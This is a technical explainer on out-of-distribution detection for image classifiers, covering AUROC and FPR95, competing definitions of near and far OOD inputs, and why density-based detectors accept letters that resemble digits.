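# Near and Far Out-of-Distribution Inputs, and How Evaluation Should Treat Plausible Mistakes

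## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how its errors are counted

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that aims to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier produces an answer for any picture, even one that belongs to none of its classes. An OOD detector is a further test, run alongside the classifier, to determine whether to use that answer or set it aside.

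The last layer of a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits produces ten numbers, called logits, one per digit. A function called the softmax turns them into ten probabilities that sum to one. If the input is a handwritten K, the network has no eleventh output for "not a digit", so the digits share all of the probability, and often a single digit gets most of it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports a digit classifier that gave its top-scoring digit an average probability of 92% on pictures of typeface characters and 91% on random noise.

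### Inputs, scores and thresholds

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the distribution the model was trained on, or belongs to one of the classes the model learned. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Most benchmarks use the class definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that knows ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, for which a picture of an apple is OOD. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier that knows dogs, because it still shows a dog.

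Their formal definition treats a picture and its label as a pair. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies among pairs that the ID distribution almost never produces. A neatly drawn letter O may match some zero pixel for pixel, but the pair "this picture, letter O" never occurs among digits, so the O is OOD. The detector receives only the picture, so it has to treat the O and the matching zero identically. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, state the narrower goal of separating ID inputs from those which "clearly do not belong" to the task. By that standard, accepting the O is arguably not a failure. Benchmarks mostly keep to the class rule, which needs only the labels that a dataset already has.

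To make its decision, a detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. With scores arranged so that higher means more like the training data, the rule is:

accept x as ID if s(x) ≥ τ; otherwise flag x as OOD.

The detector makes an error when it accepts an OOD input or rejects an ID input. Raising τ makes the first error less common and the second more common. If the classifier labels an accepted 7 as a 1, that mistake is not counted as a detector error.

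From here on, ID is the positive class. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepts, and the true positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it accepts.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

The two most common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here are ten invented scores for a digit classifier.

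| Digit (ID) | Score | Letter (OOD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | O | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.97 | l | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.96 | S | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | K | 0.55 |
| 7, badly written | 0.62 | M | 0.40 |

To compute AUROC, we compare every digit with every letter, which makes 25 pairs. A digit earns one point for each letter it outscores and half a point for each tie. The 8, the 3 and the 0 each outscore all five letters, for 15 points. The 1 outscores S, K and M and ties with l, for 3.5 points, and the bad 7 outscores only K and M, for 2. The total is 20.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.82. Ties also occur outside toy examples because limited numerical precision can make confidence values indistinguishable. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a conservative version of AUROC for that case.

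Computing FPR95 starts with choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits. For five digits that is 4.75, and no threshold accepts exactly that many. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, handles finite lists by using the largest threshold that still keeps at least 95% of the positives. Its positives are the anomalies, but the rule works for either class. Here the detector must accept all five digits, so τ is 0.62. At that threshold it also accepts three of the five letters (O, l and S), so FPR95 is 60%.

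A single bad 7 set that threshold. If it had scored 0.92, τ would have risen to 0.90, FPR95 would have fallen to 40%, and AUROC would have risen to 0.90. Any single image matters less in a real test set. With 10,000 test digits, the threshold can reject the 500 that score lowest. FPR95 still depends heavily on how a detector scores the least typical ID inputs, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

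### Papers that count the other way

This report follows *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which defines a false positive as an OOD image classified as ID. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) instead makes OOD the positive class, so a false positive is an ID input flagged as OOD. Zhang and colleagues do the same in their benchmark.

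Papers still define the measure in opposite ways. Of two published in May 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD examples mistaken for ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, counts ID samples mistaken for OOD. *GAFD-CC* (2025) uses the first definition, and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the second.

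The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the probability unchanged. An individual error is also easy to relabel. But a published FPR95 cannot be converted to the other convention without the underlying scores, because the threshold changes. In the toy list, a detector that must catch at least 95% of the letters has to catch all five, including the O at 0.95. It then also rejects two of the five digits, the 1 and the 7, so its FPR95 is 40%, whereas the other convention gives 60%.

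A practical reason to prefer ID as the positive class is that a detector's builder has ID data and can set the 95% threshold on a held-out part of it. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold depends on the scores of OOD inputs, which the builder usually does not have before deployment.

### Three common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. It needs no extra training, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline because OOD inputs tend to get lower values than ID inputs, even when both are high. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences in probability. For example, if one of ten logits is 5 above nine equal ones, the top class gets about 94%. This is why the score can average 92% on typeface characters and still have an AUROC of 85%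 on the same pictures.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in feature space instead. The features f(x) are the numbers that a layer inside the network computes for an input. For each class c the method takes the mean μ_c of the training features, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is

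M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A step in a direction in which training features vary widely costs little, and an equally long step in a direction in which they hardly vary costs a lot.

The third score is the log-likelihood, log p(x), under a density model, which learns from ID training images how probability is spread over possible images and assigns a density p(x) to any new one. A likelihood-based detector accepts an input when this score is high enough. The Mahalanobis score belongs to the same family because it ranks inputs exactly as the log density of the nearest class's Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution would. However, an input can have high likelihood under a deep generative model without resembling the training data (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018).

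The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They report the share of OOD images rejected at the 95% threshold, and subtracting that share from 100% gives FPR95. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 89.9%, which looks respectable, but its FPR95 was 67.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds of the house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining features from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples, raised the AUROC to 99.1% and lowered the FPR95 to 3.6%.

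A score's performance also depends on which OOD inputs it is tested on. *AOE* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 88.0% on the benchmark's "near" group, whose images are more like the training data, and 90.7% on its "far" group.

### The datasets

MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. OOD tests usually pair it with EMNIST Letters. *The EMNIST Dataset* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues), the readme that accompanies the files, lists 145,600 images in 26 balanced classes, or 5,600 per letter. A table in the paper that introduced the data, *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017), lists 37 classes and 103,600 images, but the paper's text describes a 26-class task. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (Nouri, 2026) uses 124,800 training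 and 20,800 test images, which add up to the readme's total.

An EMNIST class label alone does not show whether an image looks like a digit, because each class merges the upper and lower case of a letter. The class L, for example, contains both the capital, which few people would read as a digit, and the lower-case l, which is often just a vertical stroke.

The letters and digits both come from handwriting forms that the US standards institute NIST collected from census employees and high-school students. Cohen and colleagues note that converting the characters to 28 × 28 pixels removes their relative size, which helps distinguish a small o from a capital O or a zero. Their conversion also makes characters fill more of the frame than the original MNIST procedure did, so a detector could in principle use that difference to help tell EMNIST letters from MNIST digits. Using EMNIST's own digits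 as the ID set removes this difference, because they went through the same conversion as the letters.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. They share no classes, but some are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour images of the same size showing the digits 0 to 9, with 26,032 test images. The size of its training set varies between papers, from 73,257 images in Bitterwolf and colleagues to 604,388 in Hendrycks and colleagues. The version of ImageNet that most detection papers use has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images.

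Any of these datasets can serve as ID in one experiment and as OOD in another, and a test may mix several OOD sources. Suppose two digit detectors each have a threshold set to accept 95% of digits. Both are tested on 500 handwritten letters and 500 pictures of shoes. The first accepts 100 letters, all of which a person might read as digits, and no shoes. The second accepts 100 shoes and no letters. Both detectors have an FPR95 of 10%, and their AUROCs could also match, because these measures depend only on the scores and on which inputs are ID, not on how plausible each mistake is.

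## What makes an input near or far

Researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs near-OOD if they are close to the training data and far-OOD if they are far from it. Most would call handwritten letters near-OOD for MNIST and shoes far-OOD. But papers measure closeness in different ways, so the same image can be near in one paper and far in another.

Four inputs show the differences. Three go to a detector trained on MNIST: a handwritten letter O, a handwritten letter K, and a shoe from FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures with the same size and black background as MNIST. The fourth, an SVHN house-number digit whose curved stroke looks like a worm, goes to a detector trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a worm class, and detectors sometimes accept such digits as in-distribution.

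The distinction matters in practice because deployed systems encounter one kind more often than the other. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) argues that near-OOD inputs are more common. Its example is a medical system, which will often see patients with unusual combinations of illnesses but will less often encounter a completely broken sensor.

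### Closeness of class meaning

The simplest definition is based on how similar the classes are in meaning. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) describes near-OOD datasets as semantically similar to the ID dataset and far-OOD datasets as unrelated to it. The usual example of a near pair is CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (the OOD dataset comes first here and below). Their classes differ, but some are related, such as leopards in CIFAR-100 and cats in CIFAR-10.

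By this definition O and K are near, because letters and digits are both written characters. The shoe is far. The worm-like digit is also far, because CIFAR-100 consists of animals, plants, vehicles and other things that have little to do with numerals.

How similar two classes are depends on how broadly one describes them. Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near to CIFAR-10 because the images in both show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. All of CIFAR-100 is near under that description. Winkens and colleagues compare individual classes instead, and point out that CIFAR-10 has classes similar to CIFAR-100's leopard, such as cats and dogs, but none similar to its oak tree or orange.

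Class meaning also does not distinguish the letter O from K, since neither is closer in meaning to the number zero. People confuse O with a zero because of its shape, which a comparison of class names leaves out.

### New classes in the same style

Another approach separates semantic shift, a change in which classes appear (such as from digits to letters), from covariate shift, a change in how inputs of the same classes look (such as from sharp digits to blurred ones). *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds its benchmark around this distinction. Its near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift, while its far-OOD datasets also have obvious covariate shift, which in practice means a different style of image.

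The rule keeps the style fixed so that a detector can't do well just by picking up on colours or textures that differ between the OOD and ID pictures. Yang and colleagues mention this problem as a criticism of early benchmarks.

For MNIST, the benchmark's near group is NotMNIST and FashionMNIST, because their background style is similar to MNIST's. The far group is a set of textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and Places365, a set of scene photographs. The shoe is therefore near. The O and K are also near, if we ignore that characters fill more of the frame in EMNIST than in MNIST. The benchmark includes neither letter, because NotMNIST contains only the letters A to J, in computer typefaces. The worm-like digit is far from CIFAR-100, because a street photograph of a number differs from that dataset in both class and style.

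If an input counts as near because it has the same background as the training images, a shoe can count as near to digits. But nobody would read the shoe as a digit, and a detector can use its outline to reject it. A near label under this rule means that the detector can't use a difference in background, though other easy cues may remain.

Version 1.5 of the benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, has no test with MNIST as the ID dataset, so it no longer classifies NotMNIST or FashionMNIST as near. MNIST appears only as a far-OOD dataset for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The near group for each of those two is still the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, as in 2022. In the far groups, SVHN has replaced FashionMNIST, which explicitly makes the worm-like digit far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues base these groups on image content and still try to keep covariate shift small in the near groups.

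The bigger change is to ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to decide by meaning which datasets were near, so they used the performance of existing detectors instead. Detectors did worse on SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images, so these became near-OOD. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which the 2022 version had kept apart from its far group, became far-OOD.

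This makes "near" mean "hard to detect", and the paper treats the two as equivalent. That is practical for a benchmark, but detectors then score lower on the near group partly because of how the group is defined. The lower scores therefore aren't independent evidence that resemblance to the training data makes detection difficult. We also can't label our four inputs as near or far until someone has run detectors on them.

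### Similar in looks, different in meaning

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat looks and meaning as two separate questions. Combining the answers gives four groups:

| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar looks** | ID | Near-OOD |
| **Different looks** | Shifted | Far-OOD |

The letter O is now near for the right reason: it looks like a zero but means something else. K is less clear but probably near too, since it is made of the same kind of pen strokes. The shoe is far. The worm-like digit is near if we compare it with pictures of worms, even though most papers call its dataset far.

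Mukhoti and colleagues criticise earlier papers for using "near" and "far" without a measure that is independent of any model. Their own measures also rely on neural networks. For looks, they pass two images through a pretrained network and compare the features layer by layer:

d(x₁, x₂) = Σ_l ‖f_l(x₁) − f_l(x₂)‖² / (H_l W_l).

Here f_l(x) holds the features that layer l computes, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of that layer's grid. A small d means the images look alike, and the measure is known to agree well with human judgement. It compares only two images at a time, so someone has to choose which training images to compare an input with. The paper uses the measure to train an image generator, and averages it over the training data. For a letter O, that average would include the distances to ones and sevens, which would be large even for a real zero. The distance to the most similar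 training image would be more informative.

For meaning, they use an ensemble, which is a group of classifiers trained on the same ID data, and measure how much its members disagree:

I(x) ≈ H[(1/T) Σ_t p_t(y|x)] − (1/T) Σ_t H[p_t(y|x)].

T is the number of classifiers, and p_t(y|x) is the set of class probabilities from classifier t. H is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and grows as the probability spreads out. The formula takes the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities and subtracts the average of their individual entropies.

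Suppose one of two classifiers gives the K an 80% probability of being a 4 and a 20% probability of being a 6, while the other gives the reverse. Their average prediction is 50% for each digit, with an entropy of 0.69. Each classifier's own prediction has an entropy of 0.50, so I, the difference, is 0.19. Now suppose both classifiers give the O a 97% probability of being a 0 and a 3% probability of being a 6. The average is the same as each prediction, so I is 0.

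Mukhoti and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that an image has the same meaning as the training data. In their MNIST experiments, they kept generated images with values between 0.1 and 0.5 as near-OOD. They discarded images below that range because these coincide with ID data, and images above it because they are too dissimilar. The K would pass this filter and the O would fail it, although the O is the clearest example of near-OOD by the paper's wording. That wording depends on the true label, whereas the filter uses only the image.

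### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues proposed a measure called confusion log probability (CLP), which is based on how often classifiers mix up OOD and ID images. They considered two older measures inadequate. One depends on the numbers of classes in training and testing, so it ignores how similar the classes look. The other compares pixels, so it can only identify nearly identical images.

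To compute CLP, one pools the ID classes and the OOD classes and trains an ensemble of N classifiers to tell all of them apart. For a held-out image x, the ensemble's probability for class k is the average over its members:

c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k|x).

For a set D of OOD test images and the set C of ID classes, the measure is

CLP(D) = log[(1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{k∈C} c_k(x)].

To compute CLP, we add up the probability that the ensemble gives to the ID classes, average this over the OOD images and take the logarithm. If the ensemble were certain that every OOD image was ID, CLP would be 0. Less confusion makes CLP more negative, so a higher CLP means a nearer dataset.

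The classifiers must also learn the OOD classes, because otherwise the sum over C would be 1 for every image and CLP would always be 0. Winkens and colleagues trained five networks, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise combined, and sampled all 486 classes equally often. They write that the training data would ideally represent all possible images, and this collection is an approximation.

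For the letters, we would train classifiers on the ten MNIST digits and the 26 EMNIST letter classes. Suppose we train two. For the O, they assign the ten digits total probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, an average of 0.45. For the K, they assign 0.02 and 0.04, an average of 0.03. The average over both letters is 0.24, so the pair's CLP is ln 0.24, or −1.43. The CLP is −0.80 for the O alone and −3.51 for the K alone. The pair's value is closer to the O's because we average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the more confusable images have more influence on the result.

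A well-calibrated ensemble should not give such a letter a value much above about 0.45. If a shape is equally common among zeros and O's, and both classes appear equally often in training, the ensemble should give each class half the probability. CLP therefore places the O where we would expect it, unlike the disagreement measure.

The worm-like digit is less straightforward because an ensemble trained partly on SVHN's house numbers may recognise it from its background or from neighbouring digits. The digit's CLP could then be very low even if a detector trained only on CIFAR-100 accepts it as a worm, because CLP measures confusion for a classifier trained on both datasets.

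CLP also depends on which dataset is ID. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the values for individual CIFAR-100 classes range from −7.4 to −0.8, meaning that between 0.06% and 45% of the probability goes to CIFAR-10 classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the values for CIFAR-10 classes range from −4.5 to −2.6, or 1% to 7%. A likely reason is that every CIFAR-10 class has related classes in CIFAR-100, while many CIFAR-100 classes have none in CIFAR-10.

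CLP values are less reliable for far datasets. The ensemble classifies SVHN, Places365 and noise almost perfectly, so their CLP depends on very small probabilities. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering of these datasets is only as good as the classifiers' calibration.

### The cut-off at 6.5

Winkens and colleagues did not set a boundary between near and far, but Keshtmand and colleagues later set one at an absolute value of 6.5. They call a pair of datasets near if all its absolute values are below 6.5, far if all are above it, and "near & far" if there are some on each side. They chose 6.5 by hand to separate the datasets in their study.

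Their values are also not comparable with the original ones, because they compute a separate CLP for each ID class over the whole OOD dataset and report the lowest and highest, instead of adding up the probabilities of all ID classes. A value of −6.5 corresponds to an average probability of 0.15% for one class. If every ID class were at that level, the total would be 1.5% for an ID dataset with ten classes and 15% for one with a hundred. How strict a given cut-off is therefore depends on the number of ID classes.

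This may be why the two papers label the CIFAR pairs in opposite ways. Winkens and colleagues label CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as near, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 as both near and far. Keshtmand and colleagues label CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as both near and far, with values from −7.74 to −4.94, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 as near, with values from −4.80 to −3.53. The range in the first paper shows how much the OOD classes differ from one another, while the range in the second shows how the confusion spreads over the ID classes.

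FashionMNIST has CLP values from −7.26 to −7.15 against MNIST, which makes it far under the −6.5 cut-off, although the 2022 benchmark labels it near. Adding up the probabilities for the ten classes gives a total of about 0.7% to 0.8%, or a CLP of around −4.9, which would count as near under the same cut-off. The cut-off also doesn't match how the original paper uses the terms, since the paper gives the oak tree class, with a CLP of −5.34, as an example of a far class.

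The later paper does not apply the boundary strictly. SVHN against CIFAR-10 ranges from −7.25 to −6.27, on both sides of the 6.5 cut-off, but Keshtmand and colleagues discuss it as a far pair. The cut-off is best understood as a way to sort the pairs in that one paper, and there is no reason to apply it to other datasets or ensembles.

### The same inputs under each definition

*FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) instead defines near-OOD as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, and far-OOD as semantic shift, where new classes appear. Taken literally, this definition makes all four of our inputs far, because none belongs to a training class.

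This definition also makes CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 a far pair. To keep calling the pair near, one would have to wrongly describe it as covariate shift without semantic change. Both datasets come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so their style is nearly the same, but their classes are all different.

The definitions also conflict on a blurred picture of a 7. It is near-OOD under Aathreya and Canavan's definition, "shifted" under that of Mukhoti and colleagues, and ID under the class rule that most benchmarks follow.

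Applied to the four inputs, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Letter O | Letter K | Shoe | Worm-like digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class meaning | Near | Near | Far | Far |
| Same style, new classes (Yang and colleagues) | Near | Near | Near | Far |
| Similar looks, different meaning (Mukhoti and colleagues) | Near | Probably near | Far | Near |
| CLP of the single image | Near | Farther than O | Far | Probably far |
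| Same classes, new style (Aathreya and Canavan) | Far | Far | Far | Far |

The entries differ within every column, so a claim that a detector is good at near-OOD detection is hard to interpret unless it comes with the two datasets and the measure of closeness.

### Near datasets and near inputs

Most of these definitions label whole datasets, but a detector accepts or rejects one input at a time. A dataset's label describes its images only on average, or describes how someone collected them.

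CIFAR-100 is the standard near dataset for CIFAR-10, but its classes vary widely in how near they are. Winkens and colleagues report a confusion log probability (CLP) of −1.93 for leopards and −5.34 for oak trees, which means the ensemble gives CIFAR-10 classes about 15% of the probability on leopard pictures and 0.5% on oak trees. The least confusable CIFAR-100 class has a CLP of −7.4, only slightly above the −7.6 of the most confusable house-number class. When they grouped classes by how often the ensemble confused them, apples and oranges ended up closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes.

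Labeling classes as near or far is more precise, but it has the same problem. EMNIST's class L, for instance, mixes capital L's with lower-case l's that look just like a 1. Some people write O's with a tail or a gap that no zero would have.

A far dataset can likewise contain near inputs, and its CLP may not reveal them. For example, a digit detector might be tested on 1,000 OOD images, ten of which look like digits. The ensemble gives each of those ten a total digit probability of 0.45 and each of the other 990 a probability of 0.0001, so the average is 0.0046 and the CLP is −5.4. A second dataset in which every image has a digit probability of 0.0046 has the same CLP, but the ensemble is unlikely to confuse any of its images with a digit. If the detector accepts ten images from each dataset, it may make ten plausible mistakes on the first but will make none on the second.

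Labeling whole datasets as near or far therefore can't identify plausible mistakes. If we excused every false positive from a near dataset, under the 2022 rule we would excuse a digit detector for accepting shoes. If we treated every false positive from a far dataset as a clear error, we would count the worm-like digit as one even if most people would call it a worm.

Computing CLP for single images, as Winkens and colleagues do in one analysis, solves part of this problem because it could pick out the ten digit-like images above. However, an ensemble may rely on cues that people would ignore. If it learned to recognise EMNIST letters by how much of the frame they fill, it would give a perfectly round O a low CLP, although a person shown that picture alone might well call it a zero.

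## Why inputs that resemble training data are accepted

Even a correctly built detector can accept a letter O, because an O that matches a zero gets the same score. The expected number of such errors depends on how much the ID and OOD inputs overlap, which also limits how well any detector can perform.

### What a density model learns from digits

Training a density model on handwritten digits adjusts it to give high density to the digits in the training set. The total probability over all possible images is one, so assigning more of it to digit-like images leaves less for all others. No two people draw a zero in exactly the same way, so a sound model also gives high density to digits outside the training set, such as zeros that are a little narrower, rounder or more slanted than the training examples.

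Most handwritten O's are closed loops too, so they lie in the same range. The model receives only pixel values, so it has no information about who wrote the character, which word it came from or whether the writer meant it as a letter.

More data or a larger network would not change this. A perfect model would return the true density of digits, which is high for a round O because people often draw zeros that way. It could reject the O only by also rejecting zeros of the same shape. If a tenth of all digits are zeros and every O looks like a zero, a threshold that accepts 95% of digits can reject at most half of the zeros, and it reaches half only if it rejects no other digits. Even then, it would accept half of the O's.

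The same model should give a K a low density, since few digits consist of a vertical stroke with two arms. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (2019) reports this pattern for a flow, a type of density model that uses reversible steps to convert images into points from a simple bell-shaped distribution. After training on MNIST, the flow gave lower likelihoods to the typeface letters of NotMNIST and the clothes of FashionMNIST than to digits. The pattern does not always hold. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihoods to digits than to clothes, even though the two look very different.

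### Density thresholds as a test against a uniform alternative

A density threshold looks like a rule about ID data alone, but it contains an assumption about OOD data. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace the point to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, which treated detection as a choice between two explanations of an input. Either x came from the ID density p_in or it came from an OOD density p_out. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

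Λ(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x).

A high ratio favours accepting x as ID. Bishop suggested using a constant for p_out, to express the idea that OOD inputs could be anywhere. If p_out(x) = c for every image, then

p_in(x) ≥ τ exactly when Λ(x) ≥ τ/c,

so thresholding the ID density is the same as a likelihood-ratio test against a uniform alternative. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes how one might set the threshold, for example so that 95% of the ID probability lies above it, which is also the threshold that FPR95 uses.

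For 28 × 28 images, a uniform distribution over pixel values almost always produces static. A density threshold on digits is therefore the ideal test for telling digits from static, but not necessarily for telling them from letters.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the density threshold gives the best possible AUROC when OOD inputs are uniform. Their derivation also gives the general condition for this result, which is that density must rank inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Inputs with the same ID density must therefore also have the same OOD density. A uniform OOD distribution is the simplest that meets this condition, but a few others do too. For example, if ID and OOD data both follow bell curves centred on zero and the OOD curve is wider, the ratio falls steadily as the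 ID density falls, so the density threshold is again optimal.

Letters don't meet the condition. A zero and an 8 may have the same density among digits, but people write letters that look like a zero far more often than letters that look like an 8. An ideal detector would therefore be more likely to reject the zero, but a density threshold treats the two equally.

The assumption that OOD data are uniform also depends on how we represent inputs. Järve and colleagues show that stretching the scale used to measure inputs can reverse which of two points has the higher density. OOD data that are uniform over pixel values will generally not be uniform over a network's features. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

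Detectors that don't mention density also rely on this assumption. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors only estimate how common an input is among ID data, and so treat OOD inputs as uniformly distributed. The Mahalanobis score is one example.

### The best possible test

If we knew p_out, we could threshold the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) no other test would accept fewer OOD inputs while accepting the same share of ID inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the usual detection metrics depend on a score only through its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, so the likelihood ratio gives the best value of each.

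An invented example with only four possible shapes shows the difference between the two scores:

| Shape | Share of digits | Share of letters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stroke | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Loop | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Figure 8 | 19% | 1% | 19 |
| K | 1% | 74% | 0.01 |

A density detector ranks the stroke highest, then the loop, the 8 and the K, and its AUROC is 82.8%. The likelihood ratio ranks the 8 highest, then the loop, the stroke and the K, which raises the AUROC to 90.2%. But both detectors have to accept strokes, loops and 8's to accept at least 95% of digits, so both accept 26% of the letters. Knowing the distribution of letters improves the ranking here but doesn't reduce FPR95.

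How well any test can do depends on the total variation distance d between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. In the example, strokes, loops and 8's together make up 99% of digits and 26% of letters, so d is 0.73. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same input, and 1 − d measures the overlap.

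By this definition, the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts can exceed the share of OOD inputs that it accepts by at most d:

TPR ≤ FPR + d.

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this inequality to limit attacks that try to identify a model's training data. It also limits AUROC. On a plot of TPR against FPR, the ROC curve has to stay below a line that starts at height d and rises at 45 degrees. The part of the square above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − d, so its area is (1 − d)²/2. AUROC is the area under the curve, which gives

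AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) writes the same expression as ½ + d − d²/2 and calls it the AUROC of the best possible detector, but in general it is only an upper limit. For the four shapes, the limit is 96.4%, while the best test achieves 90.2%. A detector can reach the limit only if the two densities are equal wherever they overlap. An older bound by Shapiro, quoted in *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021), has the same form but replaces d with √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is another measure of overlap.

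### The overlap model

A simple model shows how much confusable inputs could affect the standard metrics. Assume that a share e of the OOD inputs has exactly the same distribution as the ID data, and that a detector can separate the rest perfectly. A random ID input outscores every separable OOD input. Against a confusable one, it wins half the time on average. AUROC is therefore

(1 − e) × 1 + e × ½ = 1 − e/2.

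A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of the confusable OOD inputs and none of the others, so FPR95 is 0.95e. No other score can achieve a lower FPR95, because the likelihood ratio is the same for every ID input.

Suppose a digit detector is tested on 26 equally frequent letters, three of which (say O, I and L) are fully confusable with digits. The confusable fraction e is then 3/26, or 11.5%, which gives an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 11.0%. A perfect density model would get the same results, so further training could not improve them.

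Real detectors also accept some of the other letters. If they accept each of the other 23 letters 1% of the time, 2,600 test letters (100 of each) produce 285 false positives from the three confusable letters and 23 from the others, so the three letters account for about 93% of the total. Their share falls to 71% if the detector accepts the other letters 5% of the time, and below half once that rate passes 12.4%. We should therefore expect most false positives to be confusable letters only when the detector is good at rejecting the others.

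The three-letter case is simplified, partly because EMNIST merges upper and lower case, and its classes L and I contain many images that look nothing like a 1. If only half the images in each of these classes could be mistaken for a 1, e would be 2/26, AUROC would be 96.2% and FPR95 would be 7.3%.

The model also assumes that confusable letters look like digits in general, but an O looks like a zero and never like a 4. This simplification has a surprisingly large effect on AUROC. Suppose that O's look exactly like zeros, that I's and L's look exactly like ones, and that all ten digits are equally common. The best test would then score the other eight digits highest, followed by zeros, because only one letter resembles them, and then ones, because two letters do. Its AUROC would be 99.0% and its FPR95 would be 7.7%.

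A density detector can't make this adjustment, and it may do worse than the simple model predicts. If it gives ones the highest density, perhaps because they are the simplest shape, then I's and L's score higher than nearly every digit. If O's score in the middle of the digits' range and the other 23 letters are perfectly separated from the digits, AUROC falls to 90.8%. The same three letters can lower a detector's AUROC by one percentage point or nine, depending on how it ranks the digits they resemble.

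### Experiments with letters and digits

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and used the classifiers' confidence to separate digits from 20,800 EMNIST letters. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 88.0% on the letters, compared with 98.0% on FashionMNIST, 98.8% on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and 99.1% on random noise. They write that one should not expect 100% on letters, because even people can't tell some of them, such as i and l, from digits.

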